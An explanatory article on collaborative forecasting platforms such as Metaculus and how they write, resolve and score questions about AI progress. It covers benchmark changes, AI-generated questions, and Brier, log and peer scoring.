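# Collaborative forecasting platforms for AI progress: how they combine predictions and how accurate they have been

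## What a collaborative forecasting platform is

A collaborative forecasting platform is a website where many people estimate how likely future events are. The operator combines the estimates into one number, publishes it while the outcome is still unknown, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. The main example for artificial intelligence (AI) is Metaculus, which started in 2015. Its users forecast anything from the next score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Metaculus groups many of these questions into series, such as "Future of AI" (20 questions) and "Five Years After AGI" (31 questions).

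A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely an event is. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of forecasting work, says numbers are useful because a reader can't tell whether "probably" means 60% or 90%. A single forecast can rarely be shown to be wrong, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. But across many forecasts, about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Forecasters call this agreement calibration, and measuring it requires many questions with known answers.

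### One question from writing to resolution

Each question on a forecasting platform is about the future and has a date and written rules that decide its outcome. Without such rules, two honest people could read the same news in January 2027 and disagree about whether AI systems had become much better at abstract reasoning during 2026. Metaculus has a question on roughly this subject: "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. A score on this benchmark measures something much narrower than abstract reasoning, but people can look it up.

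According to Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, staff reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think the question is important enough.

The question then opens for forecasts. Many questions have a Yes or No outcome, and forecasters answer them by moving a slider to the probability of Yes. The ARC-AGI-2 question is numeric, so forecasters spread 100% over the possible scores, putting more on the scores they think are more likely. Questions about dates work the same way, with the 100% spread over possible dates. The platform hides the combined forecast at first because early forecasts might anchor later ones. Forecasters can revise or withdraw their forecasts until the question closes.

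An aggregate is one probability or distribution that the platform computes from many forecasts. Metaculus's main aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A copy of the Metaculus feed on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, shows the ARC-AGI-2 question with 724 forecasters and an estimate of 91.4 out of 100. This means the crowd thought the best score was about as likely to be above 91.4 as below it. The same feed shows only 41 forecasters for a question about the human population five years after AGI. Both estimates appear in the same format, so a reader who looks only at the estimates would miss the difference in the number of forecasters.

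Metaculus illustrates the median with a yes/no question that has three forecasters. On day one Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on day two at 20%, and the median drops to 60%, where a plain average would have dropped to 53%. After day three Bailey withdraws, and the prediction falls to 50% although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts. One departure can therefore move the published number on a question with few forecasters, even without any news, but it hardly matters when there are hundreds.

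The ARC-AGI-2 question runs until the end of 2026. A Metaculus administrator will then compare the published scores with the written rules and enter the result, which is called the resolution. Only administrators can resolve a question; the person who wrote it has no say. If the facts stay unclear or the rules don't cover what happened, the administrators void the question and nobody gains or loses points. Otherwise, each forecaster gets a score for the time their forecast stood. Metaculus uses a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average when they report what they believe. If the three-person question resolves Yes, Alex, who stayed at 80% for all five days, finishes well ahead and Cedar finishes well behind.

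### Polls, markets and panels

Metaculus is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and are scored on them rather than trading. Anyone can sign up. The rewards are mostly a place on the yearly leaderboards, medals, and cash in some tournaments. Taking part can require little effort. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, announced on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gave entrants until 17 January to submit their probabilities. Their shares of the $10,000 in prizes depended on their forecasts at that deadline, and nothing they did later in the year affected them. The public can see the aggregate forecast and its history, the forecasters' comments, how each question resolved, and a running record of the aggregate's accuracy.

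Good Judgment Open is a prediction poll too. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, people can forecast, compare their accuracy with the crowd's, and challenge each other's reasoning. Metaculus also encourages shared reasoning in its comments, so the GJ Open operators' claim that other forecasting sites lack it seems too strong. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the US research organisation RAND, runs a third public poll. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power and one of the platform's most accurate forecasters, says in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he joined when it was called CSET-Foretell. It later became INFER-Pub and then took its present name.

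In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an event instead of entering a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* likens these markets to stock markets for beliefs about the future. Typically a share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance will buy at 30 cents, and enough such buying pushes the price up, so the price can serve as the forecast. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold mainly uses a play currency. All three require participants to put up a stake, and they publish a price with the trading behind it. Prediction markets have also grown far larger than forecasting polls. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes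 2026 as the year in which an obscure hobby became a multi-billion-dollar industry.

An invited panel works differently because the organisers choose the people. The best-known panels on AI are those of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. FRI recruits AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. It asks everyone the same questions, requests reasons along with the numbers, and publishes each group's median answer, usually in a report. Its early funding was $6.3 million over three years, partly for experiments on forecasting techniques, according to a grant text on Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. A panel is slower and smaller than an open site, but its organisers know who answered, so they can compare the specialists with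 the generalists. The crowd on an open platform selects itself, and it's hard to say how it differs from any other group one might have asked.

### Surveys and trend models

A panel resembles a survey of AI researchers, and there is no sharp line between the two. In a one-off survey, though, each respondent answers once and never revises, and usually nobody scores the answers afterwards, even when the questions have right answers. An ordinary opinion poll differs even more. Metaculus gives the example of a Gallup question about how worried people are about the environment, which has no right answer. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, prepared survey questions for 500 academics, and Metaculus (2025) offered $2,500 in prizes to users who forecast on the same subjects, so that the group could compare the survey results with those of a prediction poll.

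A modeller can forecast without a crowd by fitting a trend curve to past data, such as benchmark scores by date, and reading off the value at a future date. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* distinguishes this from judgmental forecasting by the data available. Weather forecasters and supply-chain analysts have large sets of structured data. No such data exist for an untested technology or an event that has never happened, so someone has to use their judgement.

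In practice forecasters mix the two. Heim told RAND that he asks whether a trend in AI is linear or exponential, then updates his probabilities as new data come in. Platforms also publish their own projections. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems would overtake its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records, by mid-2027. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning one tournament is a weaker result than beating the Pro Forecasters over many questions, so the win does not settle the projection.

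### From an intelligence programme to Metaculus

Much of the method comes from US intelligence research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation from June 2010 to June 2015. Its purpose was to find better ways to collect, weight and combine the judgements of many analysts. Research teams competed in a tournament with about 100 to 150 questions a year on world events.

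The Good Judgment Project entered the contest in 2011 under Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore. It recruited several thousand volunteers, mostly talented amateurs rather than regional specialists, and taught them basic forecasting practice and how to resist common biases. An algorithm then combined their forecasts. The project won both seasons of the contest and, by its own account, was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. From the summer of 2013 it was the only team that IARPA still funded. Its organisers also put the best volunteers, the first superforecasters, into their own groups. The often-repeated claim that these forecasters did 30% better than intelligence officers with access to classified information reached the public through press reports and deserves more caution than the tournament result.

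Several later projects grew out of the programme. The company Good Judgment Inc began work in July 2015 and opened Good Judgment Open to the public that September. IARPA also backed SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology at George Mason University. The original tournament's questions were geopolitical, however, and its yearly seasons favoured events that would settle soon. The Good Judgment Project's victory is therefore good evidence that its method works for short-term geopolitical questions, but only indirect evidence that it works for forecasting a technology over ten or twenty years.

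Metaculus has focused on science and technology since the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, including AI. In September 2022 Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public-benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The charter commits it to developing the forecasting community, informing organisations that serve the public good, widening public access to forecasts, and reporting on all of these each year. In the same announcement, Metaculus reported the site's millionth prediction and a new team for AI forecasting.

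In 2024 Metaculus rewrote its software and released it as open source. Metaculus reported that by early 2025 a third of the people contributing code came from outside the company and a dozen organisations had made their own copies of the software.

Metaculus reports that by its ninth year, around 2024, it had collected 1,926,071 predictions on 10,357 questions, or about 186 per question, and that 5,463 of those questions had resolved. In early 2025, more than 17,000 people registered for a single contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, over ten times the previous year's number, though registering takes much less effort than forecasting regularly.

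The money has come largely from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which lists five grants to Metaculus totaling nearly $11.9 million, including $11.25 million for developing the platform. According to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Platform Development 2024*, the aim was to get better forecasts in fields where the funder itself works, such as AI and pandemic preparedness. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Metaculus also earns money by hosting tournaments for partners, hiring out its Pro Forecasters, and setting up private forecasting spaces. This paid work will presumably have to cover more of the costs.

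### The claim behind the platforms

People build collaborative forecasting platforms because they believe that many scored forecasts, once combined, are more informative about AI progress than a single expert's forecast. Metaculus makes this claim about forecasting in general in *Less Noise, More Truth*, reporting that its Community Prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile of the Astral Codex Ten contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. These self-reported results are impressive, but they don't show that the Community Prediction would beat a leading AI researcher on a question about AI, because the other contestants were mostly members of the public and AI was only one of several topics.

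Individual errors cancel out when people are wrong in different directions, and Metaculus itself says the whole group must not share a bias. It seems forecasters might share one about AI, since they read the same papers and news. If nearly all of them underestimate the pace of progress, the median forecast will too, however many people join. Scores can expose a shared error only after the questions resolve, which takes a year or so for a benchmark question and could take decades for a question about AGI.

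## Writing questions about AI progress that can be settled

"AI will reach human level by 2030" is too vague for a forecasting platform. To turn it into a question, the writer has to choose a measure, a threshold, a data source and a deadline, and decide in advance what happens if the source fails. Forecasters call this operationalization. Astral Codex Ten's notice for the 2027 contest gives a weather example. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is a poor question, and a better one is whether NASA's GISTEMP data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

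Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) shows the parts of an AI question. It covered a yearly contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and compared models by their accuracy, as listed in one named column of the organisers' leaderboard. Forecasting stopped on 3 November 2025. Good Judgment Open also wrote fallback rules for a companion question on the winning score. A disqualified model's score wouldn't count, and if the organisers postponed their deadline, the question's closing date would move with it.

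A writer can turn the same measurement into a binary, numeric or date question. A binary (Yes or No) question sets both a threshold and a deadline, as in "Will any model pass 50% before 2027?" A numeric question sets only the deadline, and a date question sets only the threshold. A binary question with a 50% threshold resolves No whether the best score is 5% or 49%, so readers learn more about near misses from a numeric question.

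Numeric and date questions also need a range. For Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 forecasters gave a median of about 24, with half of the probability between 22 and 26.7. The range stopped at 30, and forecasters gave an 8.7% probability to higher scores. The range of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) runs to the year 2200. Forecasters gave a 1.5% probability to later dates, which presumably also covers "never".

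### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Metaculus opened the "weakly general AI" question in January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the same subject under a grander title. Its author wanted a definition that connected with established benchmarks. A single unified software system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

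- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The test must be of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the solver works out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the exam pages. The system's training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
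- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. The question's author added this requirement to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The date that counts is when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later.

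By late 2026, a single leading model looks easily capable of the first three skills. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, argued in early 2026 that AI had already met three of the four requirements. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), a second-hand summary, he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to pass all four. The summary also gives the SAT result as about 75% accuracy, which isn't the same as the 75th percentile.

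The rule about training data is a bigger obstacle than the exam itself. Developers train their models on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish a full list of it, so outsiders can't confirm that a model was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, and it may well have been trained on more. On a strict reading, a system that solves the mathematics easily could still fail to meet this rule.

Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the Atari requirement in a unified system, though older game-playing programs come close in one respect. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) reports that DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. However, Agent57 needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't discuss an SAT problem. Grace was assessing a different prediction, from a 2016 survey, about outperforming professional game testers on "all Atari games". She thought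 the result was "probably enough". A firmer verdict would be hard to justify, because the published baseline and the survey's wording don't quite match.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, provides better evidence. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A system that learns new games this efficiently might manage Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge needs well-timed jumps, so someone would still have to run the experiment.

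Metaculus's question on the "first general AI system" sets a higher bar. Its tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question for Manifold's traders, preserves an older wording with these requirements:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The judges' instructions are to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to expose the machine.
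- Control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, from instructions meant for people.
- Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large exam dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer to each.

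The "unified" clause is nearly the same, and the question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the author and two experts.

The exam requirement appears to be met, as developers have reported averages above 90% for their leading models since 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that the requirement had also become easier by March 2026, with the 90% average kept but the 75% minimum for every subject removed. Forecasts from before and after the edit were therefore about slightly different events, although the edit probably mattered little while the robot requirement was unmet. The programming requirement seems achievable too, but a current APPS score is hard to find because developers now mostly report newer benchmarks.

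The Turing test is more contested. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, four faculty members there argue in a *Nature* comment that artificial general intelligence has arrived and that machines can now do what Turing described. But Turing described a text conversation, which is much easier than two hours of hostile questioning with images and audio. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, but its entry for Turing's test cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. No system that meets the other requirements appears to have performed the model-car task in a public demonstration.

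Both questions were open in March 2026, and there is no sign that Metaculus has resolved either since. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. Under the rules, a credible statement by developers that a system satisfies the listed criteria can resolve either question. Brockman did not say that any system did, and, as the AGI Society points out, neither man named a definition or a test.

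### When a benchmark changes after the question opens

Benchmark questions avoid most of these arguments about meaning, but the organisation that runs the benchmark can change it. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model itself was the same for both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model keeps from one step to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. With the new Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed.

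Scores also depended on the reasoning setting. ARC Prize reports Standard scores from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the Provider Adapter scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%. A question that asked only for "Astra's score" would have a dozen possible answers.

Suppose someone had written a question in April on whether any model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027. If the rules specify the highest verified score on the foundation's leaderboard, the question should resolve Yes, because ARC Prize has said it will list both results there. If they specify the Standard harness, Astra's result doesn't resolve it. If they don't mention harnesses, an administrator has to choose, and there's a reasonable case for each answer. The higher score shows what the model can do with the tools its developer built for it. But ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from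 different companies, and forecasters in April couldn't have known about the other harness. The Standard score therefore seems the fairer choice when the rules don't specify a harness.

Traders on Manifold had a milder version of this problem. Under its rules, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* would be settled using the verified leaderboard. In April 2026 ARC Prize made its scoring more generous, and the question's creator decided to use the new scoring because the data for the old scoring weren't public. The creator of a Manifold question about which lab would reach 50% first worried that somebody might win by submitting a trivial harness around an existing model, and wanted a "relatively plain" model to count. Both of Astra's best scores are above 50%, so the choice between them hardly matters at that threshold, but it would decide the outcome at 70% or 90%.

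Cost can also make a question harder to settle. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but every Astra run in the September announcement cost over $17,000. The note may be out of date, but a question writer who names the leaderboard as the only source should still check which results the organisers leave out. On Manifold, the writer had set a cost limit in advance for an earlier ARC question. OpenAI's o3 passed the 85% threshold but cost well over the limit, so a trader could cite the rule to argue that the question should resolve No.

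FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raises a different difficulty because the test itself contained mistakes. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to a breakdown by systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up that 42%.

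Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and removed 7. If all 19 had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the old version. Someone who gave a 10% chance to a score above 80% might therefore have been too optimistic because of errors in the test rather than the limits of AI. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A question about which model leads would therefore probably have resolved the same way on both versions, while a question about whether a score passes a threshold might have resolved differently.

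If a FrontierMath question's deadline passed before 12 June, the platform should normally keep its original resolution, since people were forecasting the score that Epoch would publish. If the question was still open and its rules named the original version, the platform should use scores on that version for as long as they are available. If the rules named no version, the corrected set is the natural choice because it measures what people thought the old one measured, although the writer chose the threshold with the faulty test in mind. Questions about when a model will pass a threshold are harder, because Epoch also rescored some older models, and one of them could turn out to have passed it months earlier. For these, the platform could follow Metaculus's rule for general AI and use the date when the system's capabilities first became public.

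An administrator could void the question in any of these cases. Voiding treats the forecasters equally, but if platforms did it often, their track records would omit many of the questions where AI progress had made the test unusable.

### Questions written by AI agents

Writing rules this carefully takes time, and AI systems can now do much of the work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their company, FutureSearch, built it from language models that can search the web. They started from 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles, along with 500 revenue forecasts for large US companies. An agent proposed one to seven rough questions for each seed, 14,073 in all, and another agent added exact resolution criteria. In earlier experiments, models that couldn't search the web invented sources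 and proposed questions about events that had already been moved to another year.

Other agents then checked each question. A question was kept only if it received the top rating for quality, for lack of ambiguity, and for how certainly an agent could resolve it later. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up the outcomes, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent decided whenever they disagreed.

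The estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous comes from a random sample of 100, which an expert forecaster checked, finding three that should have been void. Bosse and colleagues assumed beforehand that every failure rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one failure and one success to the sample. Their estimated failure rate is therefore 4 out of 102, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put the historical rate at Metaculus at about 8%, just inside that interval, so the result is at most weak evidence that their system writes better questions than Metaculus.

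The comparison also favours short questions. None of the 1,499 ran for more than about three months, whereas Metaculus has many that run for years and give sources more time to disappear or change. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions, they rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, twice the estimated share of void questions. They accepted about three-quarters of the 149. (The paper prints 122 acceptances, but its own percentage implies 112.)

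Resolution was a weak point. Compared with the human check, the agents got four of the 100 outcomes wrong, including two questions they resolved as Yes or No that should have been void. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have voided any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and they struggled to confirm that an obscure event had not happened. Careful resolution by a person took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI.

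We can learn little from the results about questions on AI progress. The largest group of questions, 22.5%, concerned regulatory and policy actions, and AI wasn't among the 12 topics that Bosse and colleagues identified. They suggest AI development as a subject for later work. Agents could surely write a clear question about a benchmark score due in eight weeks, but it is harder to foresee that the benchmark's owner will introduce a second harness, which human writers didn't foresee either.

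### Precise questions and what people care about

A clear question can still fail to measure what it was meant to. Critics of Metaculus's general AI questions argue that apart from the Turing test the requirements are narrow tasks, so a system could complete all of them and be of little other use. Defenders reply that the system has to be unified, and that anything able to do four such different tasks could do many more. This reply is partly convincing, but "unified" only means that the system must be integrated enough to, say, talk about what it is doing. Developers may train it for the tasks as much as they like, apart from the limits on SAT exams in the training data and on hours of Atari play.

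A question can also stay open after AI has reached the ability it was meant to measure. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet the question about weakly general AI remains open, apparently because an Atari demonstration is still missing. Even so, AI in late 2026 seems at least weakly general in the sense that most people care about.

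Similarly, a question about when a model would reach 95% on ARC-AGI-3 could have resolved without any doubt about the score under the named harness, but people would still be arguing about AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* appeared when the best models scored below 1%. Astra came close to the maximum within months, but ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world doesn't. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, also called the success impressive but not proof of AGI.

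One alternative is to keep the vague idea and let people judge whether it has been met. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve Yes if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased, while another bet No because of Metaculus's Atari and "unified" clauses, so the two were in effect considering different questions. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76%, with very little money bet on it. A judge can take account of things that no rule anticipated, but traders then have to forecast the judge's opinion as well as the technology.

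In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus keep frustrating readers by "gaming resolution criteria". He also notes that markets can only cover events that somebody can observe. The second problem is harder to fix, because better wording can't make it observable whether a policy *caused* an improvement, for example.

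A set of questions can cover an idea that no single question captures. Arb Research, a research group, listed important questions about AI, and Metaculus turned part of the list into its "Future of AI" series, which includes questions on leading models, safety teams at AI companies and the EU's AI Act. Readers can use the answers together to judge whether AI is becoming powerful and well governed, and a flaw in one question has a limited effect on that judgment.

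Separate questions also provide information sooner. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI can't resolve until a single system meets all four of its requirements, which may be later than the date when different systems have met each one. Once three requirements look easy, the forecast mostly depends on when a system will meet the remaining one, which involves an Atari game, and whether someone will test it. Four separate questions would have recorded the earlier successes as they happened.

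Combining the answers is then difficult. According to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. This rule allows two failures, so a single neglected or badly worded task can't delay the verdict. But the threshold of eight and the choice of tasks are both judgements. A collection like the "Future of AI" series has no such rule, so two readers could accept every resolution in it and still disagree about how far AI has come.

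## Scoring a probability forecast

A simple scoring rule would give forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, so someone who said 80% would get 0.8 for a Yes and 0.2 for a No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show why this rule fails. A forecaster who reports the true chance of rolling a six, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% earns 0.80. The rule therefore rewards people for pushing their forecasts towards 0 or 100%. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because honest reports do best on average. The most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

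### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the reported probability of Yes and o is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is b but reports p. Her expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals b(1 − b) + (p − b)². Her report doesn't affect b(1 − b), and (p − b)² is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 70% and 0.25 when she reports 90%.

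The logarithmic score, or log score, is ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. If a forecaster believes an event has probability b but reports p, the expected score is b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p). Its slope, b/p − (1 − b)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals b, so forecasters again maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe.

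The two rules differ most near 0 and 100%. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. On the Brier score, the same move loses less than 0.02 if the event doesn't happen. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. That choice makes sense for questions about AI disasters, where 0.1% and 1% might call for different responses.

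Forecasters score best by predicting the administrator's ruling rather than the event itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a steady share of questions is resolved wrongly, forecasters can score better by keeping their forecasts away from 0% and 100%. If 2% of rulings are wrong, someone who is 99.9% sure of an event should report about 98%.

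### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. It defines the baseline score for a Yes or No question as 100 × (log₂ q + 1), so a forecast of 50% always earns 0 and a perfect forecast would earn 100.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a benchmark threshold by December. Reporting 70% gives her 48.5 points if it happens and −73.7 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 48.5 − 0.3 × 73.7, or 11.9. Reporting 90% gives her 84.8 or −232.2, for an expected score of −10.3, which is worse than she would expect from reporting 50%.

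Metaculus accepts binary forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible baseline score is −897. The median score was +17 in November 2023, so one forecast with the worst score could still cancel the points from about fifty typical ones.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 × (ln q − ln g), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave to it. A forecaster who says 70% when everyone else says 50% gets 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5), about 34, if the event happens, and about −51 if it doesn't. She can't control the other forecasts, so subtracting their scores doesn't change which forecast is best for her to report. The peer scores on a question add up to zero. The Community Prediction usually has a positive peer score because the median is better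 than most of the individual forecasts behind it.

### Scores over a question's life

Forecasters can change their predictions while a question is open, so Metaculus averages each score over the whole period the question was planned to be open. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no prediction on day one, predicts 40% on day two, raises it to 70% on day three, leaves it unchanged on day four, and raises it to 80% on day five. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Because a missed day scores 0, people have a reason to start early if they expect a positive score. But Metaculus admits that people with good judgement can score badly because they had no time to update their predictions.

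Averaging scores only up to the resolution can also reward dishonest forecasts when a question can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline, as many AI questions can. Metaculus gives the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of losing their job after a review this week and, if they survive it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. With this averaging, someone who forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards would expect a score of +68, against +36 for the honest forecaster, because a Yes this week would leave the 99% as their only scored forecast.

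Metaculus therefore scores the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. With this correction, the honest forecaster's expected score is +56 and the exaggerator's is +48. The correction can seem unfair because someone who correctly predicted an early breakthrough receives few points for it.

### Numeric and date forecasts

A numeric or date forecast is a probability curve over the possible values. Its baseline score on Metaculus is 100 × (ln d − ln u) / 2, where d is the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome and u is the height of a flat curve. The value of u is 1 if the question allows no outcomes outside its range, 0.95 if one end is open, and 0.9 if both are, which leaves 5% for outcomes beyond each open end. A curve four times as high as the flat one at the outcome earns about 69 points. If the outcome lies outside the range, Metaculus scores the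 forecast like a binary question about whether the outcome would fall there.

This score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the actual outcome. Suppose the top score on a benchmark turns out to be 92. A forecaster who put nearly all of the probability between 85 and 90 would do as badly as one who put it between 10 and 15. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for near misses. It is the integral of [G(t) − H(t)]² over all values t, where G(t) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than t, and H(t) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there on. Both scoring methods are proper. Metaculus surveyed its users, who were fairly evenly split between the two, and kept the simpler method.

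### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything useful about individual questions. In the invented example below, three people forecast the same ten questions, five of which resolve Yes.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Average baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten (five resolve Yes) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ben | 80% on five (four resolve Yes), 20% on five (one resolves Yes) | 0.16 | +28 |
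| Carl | 99% where Ben says 80%, 1% where Ben says 20% | 0.20 | −34 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, which is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. Ben is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. Carl separates the questions exactly as Ben does but is badly overconfident. He beats Ann on the Brier score but loses to her on the baseline score, so two proper scoring rules can rank the same people differently.

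*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score can hide overconfidence like Carl's. This matters to anyone who weighs a probability against costs. A company might spend money to guard against a 20% risk but ignore a 1% risk, so it would be better off using Ben's forecasts.

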